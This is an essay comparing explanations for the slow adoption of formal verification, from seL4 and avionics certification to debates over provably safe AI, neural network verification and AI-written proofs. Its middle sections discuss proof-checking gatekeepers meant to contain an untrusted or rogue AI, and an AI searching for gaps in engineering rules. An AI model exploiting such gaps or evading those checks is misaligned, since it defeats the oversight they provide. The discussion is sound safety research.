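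Whether seL4 was expensive depends on the comparison. A member of the team, writing as microkerneldude (2016) in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, put the cost of designing, writing and proving it at less than $400 a line, excluding the one-off investment in tools. Pistachio, a similar kernel with no proof, had cost a half to a third as much. The team prefers to compare seL4 with security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, but its figures for that differ tenfold. Klein and colleagues used a rule of thumb of $10,000 a line, or $87 million for a kernel of this size, while the website of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, gives $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million. seL4 cost less than even the lower figure, at under $3.5 million. Proof can therefore save money for a customer who already pays for high assurance. Most teams do not,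 and for them the relevant comparison is with ordinary code and tests.

### Four problems of scale

Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, says that their limited impact before recent advances in AI was almost always due to the scale of proofs, algorithms, tools and teams.

Proofs are long, and the people writing them cannot tell how close they are to finishing. A minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which the writer then has to carry through every theorem that depends on it. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs suggesting that a proof's length grows with the square of the statement's length. If so, a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof.

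Automatic tools avoid much of this work but are limited by their algorithms. Donaldson's example is GPUVerify, which he and his collaborators built to prove that programs for graphics processors are free of data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordination and at least one of them writes to it. To spare programmers from writing loop invariants, GPUVerify guesses many of them and discards those it cannot prove. This often worked without the programmer's help. When it failed, GPUVerify reported a possible race that looked just like a real one, and the missing invariant was usually too intricate for a graphics programmer to supply.

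Tooling is a problem because researchers tend to demonstrate methods on small, tidy languages, while companies work with macros, inline assembly and elaborate build systems. Before the makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finding tool, could analyse anything, they had to handle the many dialects of C that their customers' compilers accepted. Academics have little reason to do this work, because universities give them little credit for it.

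Finally, a company needs a team that has mastered the method and can divide the work. Agile development relies on small, independent changes, but a small change to the code can require a large change to a proof, as the seL4 team found.

Better tools would help with some of this. Support for real languages helps a tool fit into existing work, and a tool that is easier to learn makes it easier to build a team. Donaldson's diagnosis therefore only partly supports the cost view. His career supports it more directly. Around 2014 he began to experiment with fuzzing, testing a program on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. An undergraduate he recruited built a fuzzer that found more than 50 bugs in compilers for OpenCL, a language for graphics processors, with no false alarms. Google later bought a company he founded on related work.

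Donaldson knew how to use verification tools and had built one, so inexperience cannot explain his move to fuzzing, which gave him more for his effort. But fuzzing offers no guarantee, so it can replace proof only for people who mainly want fewer bugs. The typical team in Wayne's argument wants that, but it may not be enough for a developer who needs to know that an attacker cannot get past a spending limit.

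### When a proof breaks even

The cost view amounts to an inequality. Suppose that a team will keep a proof up to date for *n* releases of its software. The proof pays for itself if

*S* + *P* + *nM* < *n*(*T* + *pL*)

The left side gives the costs: *S* for writing the specification, *P* for the first proof, and *M* for maintaining both at each release. The right side gives the savings at each release. *T* is the testing and review the proof makes unnecessary, *p* is the chance that a bug would slip past the tests but not past the proof, and *L* is what that bug would cost the team.

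The proof therefore saves more than it costs once *n* is greater than (*S* + *P*) / (*T* + *pL* − *M*), provided that *T* + *pL* is greater than *M*. If maintenance costs more per release than the proof saves, the proof never recovers its cost, no matter how cheap it was to write.

The numbers below are invented, and the unit is a day of an engineer's time. They apply the formula to the payment service with a spending limit:

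| Situation | *S* + *P* | *M* | *T* | *pL* | Net saving per release | Pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service, where a bug costs 20 days and has a 1% chance | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | Never |
| Same service, with a tool that halves all the work | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | After 50 releases |
| Same original tool, but a bug costs 2,000 days | 20 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 19 | By the 2nd release |
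| Same original tool, but a regulator demands 10 days of tests that a proof can replace | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 8.2 | By the 3rd release |

An easier tool lowers *S*, *P* and *M*. In this example, it turns a hopeless investment into one that breaks even after about four years of monthly releases, while larger losses or heavier testing rules make even the hard tool worthwhile almost at once. With other numbers, the easier tool would be the deciding factor, so the inequality cannot settle the dispute. Proponents of the usability view expect the left side to decide adoption, while proponents of the cost view expect the right side to.

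The loss *L* includes only what the team would lose. If the payment service overspends and the customer bears the loss, *L* may be close to zero for the company, even though the harm is the same. A law or contract that made the company liable could make the proof worthwhile without any change to the tool.

### What certification lets a proof replace

Developers of commercial aircraft software follow the DO-178 standard to get it certified. The standard requires them to show that the running program meets its requirements, from high-level ones ("the program is never in error state E1") down to what each function must compute. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) cites an estimate that projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development. It also reports that nobody had attributed a fatality to a faulty implementation of software requirements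 since DO-178B came out in 1992. Testing had apparently caught the dangerous mistakes. In terms of the inequality, the gain from proof in aerospace was therefore probably more from reducing the need for tests than from preventing disasters.

DO-178B treated formal methods as an addition to testing. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, from an engine-controls company, Airbus, NASA and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, described the difficulties of using proofs in certification and an effort to write guidance that would make proofs a recognised approach. That effort led to DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C issued in late 2011, which allows formal verification to replace some tests.

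A developer who relies on tests also has to measure how much of the code they exercised. Low coverage can reveal missing tests, missing requirements or code that serves no purpose. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 sets four other tasks. The developer must:

- prove each requirement fully and justify every assumption behind the proof
- show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output
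- show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on
- look for code that matches no requirement, by review or by another analysis that is not formal

Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code, so the developer must also show that compilation preserves the properties proved. The developer must still test the software and hardware together. These requirements reduce the benefit of proof but do not eliminate it.

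### How Airbus and Dassault used it

Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its operational teams in 2001. For the A380, A350 and A400M, it replaced some unit tests, which check one function at a time, with a technique called unit proof. During detailed design, an engineer writes a function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions. Someone then writes the function in C, and a proof tool tries to prove that the code satisfies them, much as Dafny does for the payment service. The engineer examines whatever the tool could not prove. Airbus built the tool into the system that manages its development process, so the proofs rerun automatically during maintenance.

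Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, particularly because it makes maintenance easier. This is the opposite of what one would expect from seL4, probably because each unit proof covers a single function and its stated conditions, whereas many of seL4's invariants concern the whole kernel. The claim comes from co-authors who worked for Airbus, Dassault and a maker of verification tools, and they give no figure for Airbus's savings.

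They do give figures for Dassault, which used proof experimentally on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. Dassault wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate certain assumptions in the software, mostly limits on the range of a number. Engineers had been justifying this by hand, which took about a person-month for every release. With formal tools, an expert needs about a person-month to set up the analysis, and the ordinary verification team can then rerun it on later releases. Dassault therefore saves time only from the second release onward, roughly a person-month each time. Here, too, the setup depends on an expert, who may have to return after a substantial change to the algorithms.

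DO-178C cannot explain why Airbus began using formal methods, because Airbus started ten years before it appeared and had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative to the tests in the existing standard. The cost of those tests and the regulators' willingness to negotiate are a more plausible explanation. *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a set of slides by the American avionics company Rockwell Collins, gives three reasons for using formal methods: lower cost from catching defects early, greater confidence, and meeting certification objectives.

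The reward for using formal methods did not make the tools fit Airbus's way of working. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) write that verification had reached about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software at Airbus, and that the effect of formal techniques on efficiency had so far been limited. They blame designs written in informal pseudocode, testing systems that were incompatible with formal methods, and tools that did not work together. Engineers spent a lot of time preparing inputs for the proof tools.

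Airbus responded by building its own languages for describing designs, with compilers that turn each description into conditions for a proof or into most of a test. Engineers can prove one function and test the next without rewriting the design. Brahmi and colleagues report that once engineers supply the loop invariants, about 90% of proofs succeed automatically, and that unit proof can handle about 90% of the implementation. Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. It had not reached that goal in 2018, but Brahmi and colleagues were confident of a 50% gain on the two medium-sized projects using the new process, though they did not yet have firm productivity measurements.

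The Airbus case is unusually good evidence that usability matters once a company has a reason to want proofs. Airbus had experts, approval from regulators and a large testing bill, and it still found that poor integration was wasting much of the benefit. The case also supports the cost view, because the testing bill gave Airbus a reason to pay for years of work on its tools.

### What people in American aerospace said

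The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013), a survey of American aerospace based on interviews with 31 people at nine organisations, including NASA, Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Davis's employer, Rockwell Collins. Fourteen were experts, nine were novices, five were users and three were managers of users. Eighteen said their organisation's use of formal methods had grown over the previous five years, and two said it had fallen.

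The interviewers asked an open question about barriers and sorted the 120 answers into nine categories. The counts come from a poster on the same study, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*:

| Category | Answers | A common answer in it |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | People need a general education in formal methods (7) |
| Tools | 20 | Tools are not user-friendly (5) |
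| Industrial environment | 16 | Analysis takes too long for the project's schedule (3) |
| Engineering | 11 | Requirements are uncertain (4) |
| Certification | 11 | Formal methods earn no certification credit (4) |
| Misconceptions | 11 | People are sceptical of formal methods (3) |
| Scalability | 10 | The approach needs a way to scale (7) |
| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing (7) |
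| Cost | 6 | Formal analysis is too expensive or too risky (5) |

Cost comes last, but this is weaker evidence against the cost view than it appears, because the other categories include many cost concerns. An analysis that takes too long for the schedule is too expensive for that project, and a manager who sees no advantage over testing doubts that the proof would be worth the money. Training a workforce also costs money. One could regroup the answers to put cost near the top, just as one could move some of the education answers into usability.

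Only five interviewees called the tools hard to use, but three of them named no other barrier. Novices were less concerned than the other interviewees about tools and more concerned about misconceptions. This fits the suspicion that complaints about tools come mostly from people who have got far enough to use them. Davis also concludes that a decision at the top to use formal methods could overcome most of the schedule, certification and cost barriers. Four interviewees suggested that customers should require formal methods in new contracts.

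The survey has two weaknesses as a test of how reward affects adoption. The organisers chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. The survey also took place soon after DO-178C appeared. Four people still said that formal methods earned no certification credit, and others weren't sure that certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court. Many interviewees were probably describing a field in which the reward was new and uncertain.

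### An attempt to make requirements easier to write

NASA has tried to remove one difficulty with a tool called FRET, which lets engineers write requirements in restricted English and translates them into temporal logic. An engineer could write "the payment_service shall always satisfy total <= limit", and FRET would produce a formula requiring the total to be within the limit at every step. A second tool, CoCoSim, attaches the resulting conditions to a model of the system in Simulink, a graphical design program common in aerospace. A model checker then tests whether the model meets them.

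This spares engineers from learning the notation, but *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) identifies three remaining barriers. First, someone has to rewrite each requirement from ordinary English into FRET's version, and can introduce errors. Second, someone has to link each name in the requirement to a variable in the system, for example by finding out which signal in the design is `total`. Third, some requirements do not fit FRET's language. It cannot count events directly, so if the payment service had to lock an account after three refused requests, the engineer would need to add a variable that counts refusals.

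Wang and colleagues were testing a rival approach based on a language model, so they had a reason to emphasize these limits. They still describe FRET as generally user-friendly, and its combination with CoCoSim as the most advanced of its kind for aerospace. They note that other teams have used FRET for medical devices and industrial automation. They do not report whether FRET led more engineers to verify their systems, so the example shows that designers can make one task easier, but not how that affects adoption.

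### What aerospace can and cannot separate

Dassault used Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs that is also available to companies outside aerospace, and Airbus was moving to it in 2018. Proof tools of this kind were no easier for avionics engineers than for anyone else, but avionics engineers could use them to avoid expensive tests. Adoption at Airbus therefore counts against the strong claim that difficulty alone keeps engineers from using such tools.

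The aerospace record is much weaker evidence that reward is all that matters. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues wrote that most avionics software processes still relied on informal specifications, reviews and hand-written tests, and that fully formal development was not yet practical for most avionics products. Actual adoption may be higher than it appears, because *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes companies that routinely use proprietary verification systems but publish little about them. None of these accounts compares Airbus with a similar manufacturer that considered proof and decided against it. Such a comparison would show whether the tools, the expected savings or a lack of experts made the difference.

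Avionics companies also had an advantage unrelated to reward or ease of use, because DO-178 already required them to write down what each function should do. Airbus's engineers were writing requirements detailed enough to specify individual procedure calls before the company adopted formal methods, so turning those requirements into preconditions and postconditions was partly translation. A team building an AI agent usually has no such document and may not know how to write one.

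## The view that missing specifications are the main obstacle

According to the missing-specification view, easier tools would do little for AI safety because AI developers lack written requirements like Airbus's to start from. This argument is clearest in a dispute over two proposals for proving that AI systems are safe.

### What the two proposals promise

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers run only software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The hardware would check the proof before running the software. Since a proof is hard to find but easy to check, people could safely run code written by an AI they did not trust. However intelligent the AI became, it could not do what was provably impossible. In their example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design program,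 the DNA synthesis machine and the drones for spreading the virus would each need a proof of safety to operate.

They divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, generating code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They consider the last two steps the hard ones, but their critics think writing the specification is harder.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other path is safe. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, some way of violating it must exist, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem applies only after someone has written down both the property and the axioms that describe the system. Even then, the axioms may allow a violation that the real system does not, like the false counterexamples that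 puzzle Dafny users.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which has Tegmark and Omohundro among its 17 co-authors, presents a more general plan with three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, one can prove only how outputs relate to inputs, which is not enough to verify a requirement about harm to people.

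### Two requirements side by side

The spending limit needs very little from any of the three parts. A rule that an assistant must never manipulate its user needs a great deal:

| | Spending never exceeds the limit | The assistant never manipulates a user |
|---|---|---|
| Formal statement | For every list of requests *r* and every step *t*, total(*r*, *t*) ≤ limit | For every user *u* and every conversation *c*, not manipulates(*u*, *c*) |
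| World model | Every payment goes through the service | How each message changes what each user believes and chooses |
| Specification | A comparison of two numbers | A definition that separates manipulation from honest persuasion |
| Verifier | Dafny or a model checker | None until someone supplies the other two parts |

The two formal statements are about equally long, but `total` is a variable in the program, while `manipulates` is a name with no definition. One possible definition is that a message manipulates a user if it leads to a choice the user would not have made had they known why the assistant sent it. To make this precise, someone would have to model how the user reacts to messages, what the user would have chosen in a situation that never occurred, and what counts as the assistant's reason.

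Suppose an AI shopping assistant writes that only two pairs of headphones are left at this price. This is true, but the shop restocks every hour, and the user buys in a hurry. Some people would call this manipulation and others ordinary selling. A proof that the assistant never manipulates users would need a definition of manipulation that already decides cases like this one.

Dalrymple and colleagues find the same problems in a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about which borderline cases count as harm. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that neither is easy to formalise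 in general.

A developer could use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the real goal. One proxy is a ban on false statements, but the message about the headphones would pass. Another is whether users later say they regret the purchase, but an assistant could score well by persuading them to be pleased with it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm in normal situations but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy, a problem they call Goodhart's law.

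They also consider learning the specification from data about people's preferences. Even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data leave several sets of preferences possible, and people usually can't interpret the learned specification. A proof based on that specification might establish only that the assistant never does what a second neural network labels as manipulation.

Their worked examples show the same divide. For an AI that translates programs from one language to another, the specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one. Researchers can already formalise this in simple cases. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which restates the goal in English.

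### Proofs about models, and bridges built to fall

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed critique of both proposals. He first argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the program had no internal faults of certain kinds, but not that the landing would succeed, since a defective transistor could still have ended the mission. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

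Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be imprecise without being wrong. A model might set only an upper limit of 50 on a temperature, and that limit can be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. If the model allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, anything proved about the model also holds for the system. A monitor can watch for behaviour outside the model and switch to a cautious backup.

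This is a good answer for some physical systems. Commenters on Dickson's post pointed to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, parts of which researchers have formally verified. The proof assumes that aircraft respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical failures, but under those assumptions it concerns the actual distances between aircraft.

This answer is much weaker for people. An engineer can justify the limit of 50 with physics and measurements. For someone reading a persuasive message, the only bound defensible today is that the reader might do almost anything, which rules out nothing. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds, who had attacked the programme in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, called the claim that useful approximations like this are feasible "risible".

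Errors in the world model also accumulate with each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The calculation also requires a value for *ε*, which is difficult to establish for anything that involves human behaviour.

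Omohundro's own reply used the example of bridges, which engineers build from models and design rules, and many of which have stood for centuries. He proposed writing those rules in Lean so that anyone could check a proof that a new design follows them. A commenter objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still find a design that falls down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. The objection is serious because the programme is meant for AI systems that might search for such gaps. Against those systems, proving that a design follows the rules is much less valuable than having rules with no gaps, which better proof tools don't supply.

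Dickson and Martinez Suñe also debated how much certainty the programme needs. Dickson had written that its advocates want guarantees of no failures at all. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the 2024 proposal requires a bound on the probability of failure. Dickson answered that even a 1% chance of a DNA machine producing a bioweapon would be of little use when people are trying to misuse it. He is right if the 1% applies to each attempt, because 100 independent attempts would then have a 63% chance of at least one success. A bound of one in a million over the machine's whole life would be useful, but it would require a far more accurate world model.

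### Cells, brains and a list of approved DNA

Dickson next argues that nobody has the models these proofs would need. Showing that a new virus is harmless, he writes, would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation seems even harder to him, because the developer cannot know who will read a chatbot's answer, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

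Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve sequences and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesis machine would provably refuse anything unsigned. For the same reason, another commenter accused Dickson of attacking a straw man. But Tegmark and Omohundro had written in 2023 that design AIs would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans", so Dickson was answering a claim they had made.

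The narrower proposal is better. "The machine makes only signed sequences" is a requirement much like the spending limit, and it doesn't require simulating a body. The board still has to decide what is harmful, and the proof doesn't help with that decision. If the board approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and still meet its specification.

Ammann offers a more ambitious alternative. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require a simulated body. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proposals to prove things about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

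The third argument is that even a perfect model needs measurements of the present state of whatever it describes. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

The defenders respond that a bound needs far less data than an exact prediction. Omohundro's example is a weight on an ideal spring. Its energy *E* never changes, so its distance from the centre can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*), where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Knowing *E* and *k* is therefore enough to bound its position at all times, even without knowing where it is now. The example shows that guarantees don't always require complete measurements, but it works because physicists know a quantity that the spring conserves. Nobody has found such a quantity for a person in conversation,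 and a commenter thought it highly unlikely that complex minds built from neural networks have anything so neat. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of such minds is hard to predict in detail.

### Proving properties of the network itself

Proving something about the neural network alone might avoid the need to model people. But according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), someone would first have to formalise correct behaviour, "and if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore."

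Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, most famously local robustness. Suppose a network classifies an image *x*₀ as a handwritten 7. It is robust at that image if no slight change to the pixels alters its answer:

for every image *x* whose pixels all lie within *ε* of those in *x*₀, class(*x*) = class(*x*₀)

This avoids having to define a 7, because it requires only that the answer stay the same. For the same reason, it does not show that the answer was right, and it does not cover images that differ more.

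A verifier usually proves such a property by calculating bounds on the output of each part of the network. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and we want to show that its output never exceeds 1. Each term is at most 1, so the simplest bound on the sum is 2, which is too weak. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, since the second term is zero when *x* is positive and the first is zero when *x* is negative. The bound is 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. A large network has many units like these, and splitting on *k* of them can produce up to 2ᵏ cases.

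An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools for verifying neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools completed the 2025 round, which had 25 sets of problems. Each set had up to six hours of computing time on a machine with at most one graphics processor. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast calculation of bounds with splitting. The organisers still call verifying neural networks "an open problem". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon, which again compared tools on scalability and speed.

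The networks in the 2025 round varied widely in size. Those for avoiding aircraft collisions have 300 hidden neurons each, while VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million parameters. The largest open-weight language models have a trillion or more parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Even at one byte each, a trillion parameters would need about 40 times the memory of the largest graphics processor in the competition.

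Researchers are trying to close this gap. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies methods developers use to spread large models across many processors. Liu, Zhang and Zhao work on more precise bounds for transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

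More hardware won't be enough to verify a rule that covers every possible prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. To avoid this, it needs a structured set of prompts, such as all those that fit a certain pattern. Another idea is to train the model so that small changes to its input can never change its output much, but this reduces accuracy and yields only weak guarantees.

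Even if a developer could verify a frontier model overnight, they would still have to write a postcondition for "never manipulates a user". Proving robustness would not be a substitute, because an assistant that manipulated every user in the same way could pass a robustness check.

The defenders largely accept that large networks are too hard to verify. Omohundro agrees that existing verification methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, and Ammann agrees that the weights of large models are mostly intractable to reason about. Tegmark and Omohundro had already predicted that provable systems would generally not be neural networks. They expected AI to discover an algorithm, and people or other AIs to turn it into ordinary code that a tool could verify.

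### What the defenders would rather prove

Their main answer is a gatekeeper, a small trusted program. The AI can run any computation, but before it acts it has to give the gatekeeper a proposed action and a proof that the action meets the specification. The payment service is a very simple gatekeeper that checks the request itself instead of a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues list other targets that do not need a complex specification: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Ammann adds power grids and supply chains.

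Ammann also concedes the case that matters most to the missing-specification view, writing that formally specifying safety for a chatbot "seems intractable" because natural language is so open. Dickson and Ammann therefore largely agree about the assistant that must never manipulate its user.

They differ over how much of AI safety is left. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the programme is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that securing software, hardware and infrastructure would limit the damage that a rogue AI or a malicious person could do. This is plausible, but it concerns containing harm after something has gone wrong. Securing these systems would not stop an assistant from misleading its user.

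One of Ammann's suggestions is relevant to manipulation. If an AI must prove that its answer is correct and that no other is possible, it can only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit of influence over the reader. A commenter saw this as a way to protect people from manipulation, by letting the AI send them fewer than some number of bits. The rule can be stated precisely, though the commenter admitted that nobody knows the right number. The approach suits an AI that solves equations, but an assistant that talks to people has to choose among many acceptable replies.

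Even for ordinary software, some requirements are much harder to state than others. A programmer in the comments on Dickson's post was optimistic about proving that a program can resist attacks, but not about proving that it never harms anything else. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every other system the program might contact. A gatekeeper can limit which systems an agent contacts, but the requests it permits could still cause harm.

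Missing specifications convincingly explain why nobody can prove that an assistant is honest or benevolent, but they don't explain well why there are so few proofs about logins. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, yet they note that people keep finding security flaws in basic tools such as ssh, which provides remote access. This specification is less complete than it looks. Omohundro himself describes Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells, which a proof about the software alone would not cover. Proving even an incomplete specification would still rule out many flaws, but most developers don't do that. For these systems, much of the remaining difficulty is in building the proof, and Dickson grants that AI is likely to help with this.

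## The view that AI-written proofs make ease of use matter less

If AI can build proofs, the tools may never need to be easy for engineers to use. Proponents of this view expect the main user of a proof assistant to be an AI agent, which can work through unhelpful error messages for hours. The tools could then stay as awkward as they are without holding back adoption.

### The case for handing the tools to AI

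Much of the trouble people have with proof tools comes from translating their ideas into the tool's language. Most of the users whom Shi and colleagues observed had this problem at some point, and language models now do this translation well. Donaldson had never used Lean before proving, with AI's help, a result that connects the random generation of structured data with the languages that Turing machines accept. He made rapid progress on what became a sizeable proof, and he dates the improvement in AI to the frontier models of late 2025. But he already knew what a proof needs and lacked only the language, and few engineers share that background.

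In December 2025, Kleppmann argued that this ability would make proof economically worthwhile for far more software. He agreed with the cost view that most software had not been worth proving, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs like seL4's. He also argued that AI increases the need for proof, because people would otherwise have to review the code it produces. He preferred to have the AI prove its code correct, and imagined programmers ignoring that code as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. A specialist still had to guide the AI when he wrote, but he expected the process to become fully automatic within a few years.

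De Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, is also concerned with review. People can hardly inspect all the code that AI agents write, and the proofs may be even longer. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura said that nobody has to inspect the proofs, because someone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust only the kernel. They can also export the proof and run other checkers on it, two of which are verified.

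AI now needs less human help to write proofs than it used to. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was new, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, reported that it completed many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager". In February 2026, Theorem, a company building AI for program verification, reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translation correct. This took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. That estimate is Theorem's own, and textbook exercises are tidier than commercial software, but even a much smaller saving would change which projects are practical for teams.

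### Why an unreliable prover is good enough

Language models are useful for writing proofs because a proof is much easier to check than to find. This holds even though the models make mistakes and proofs are supposed to give certainty.

Suppose an AI agent has to supply the missing loop invariant for the payment service. It might first propose `total < limit`. Dafny rejects this because the precondition allows a user to have already spent exactly the limit. The agent might then propose `total >= spent`. No payment is negative, so this holds on every pass, but it does not imply the postcondition, and verification fails again. When the agent tries `total <= limit`, the proof passes. The two failed guesses used a little computing time, and nobody had to read them.

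A checker can make even a poor prover valuable. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one valid proof. The checker picks out the valid proofs automatically, whereas a person who had to find about five among 100 attempts might prefer to start from scratch. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat a mistake, and no number of attempts will prove a false theorem. But a model can use the error messages from failed attempts to correct later ones.

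Donaldson concludes that a model's hallucinations can at worst waste time and resources, as long as the checker works. This is true of hallucinations in the proof, but not of those in the theorem statement.

### From fuzz tests to proofs

The most ambitious test of these ideas on existing software is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a study with Theorem. It used 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing a library requires a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library function, such as one that reads an XML file.

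The researchers kept these test programs and turned their expected outcome into a theorem:

for every input *b* under 64 MB, running the compiled program on *b* ends in a normal exit

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test programs always exit normally, which rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. A fuzzer cannot establish this by trying inputs, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them.

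OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the total as about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the same figure. That is over a thousand times the length of seL4's refinement proofs. A binary with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. As De Millo and colleagues foresaw, nobody will read proofs on this scale. People won't write them by hand either, so it hardly matters whether they find Rocq pleasant to use.

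Claude worked on compiled code, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler being correct, and the libraries' maintainers did not have to rewrite anything in a new language. This removes one of the usual obstacles to fitting verification into existing work. In exchange, the proofs rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and on several other assumptions:

| Assumption | What the proof does not cover |
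|---|---|
| The program is a binary for RISC-V processors | The x86 and ARM versions that most people run |
| The binary contains all the library code it uses | Programs that load shared libraries when they run |
| The program has one thread | Errors that need two threads, like the double payment |
| Linux and the processor behave as modelled, with a fixed amount of memory | Faulty hardware and mistakes in the model |
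| The input is under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Execution starts from the fuzz test | Other ways of calling the library |

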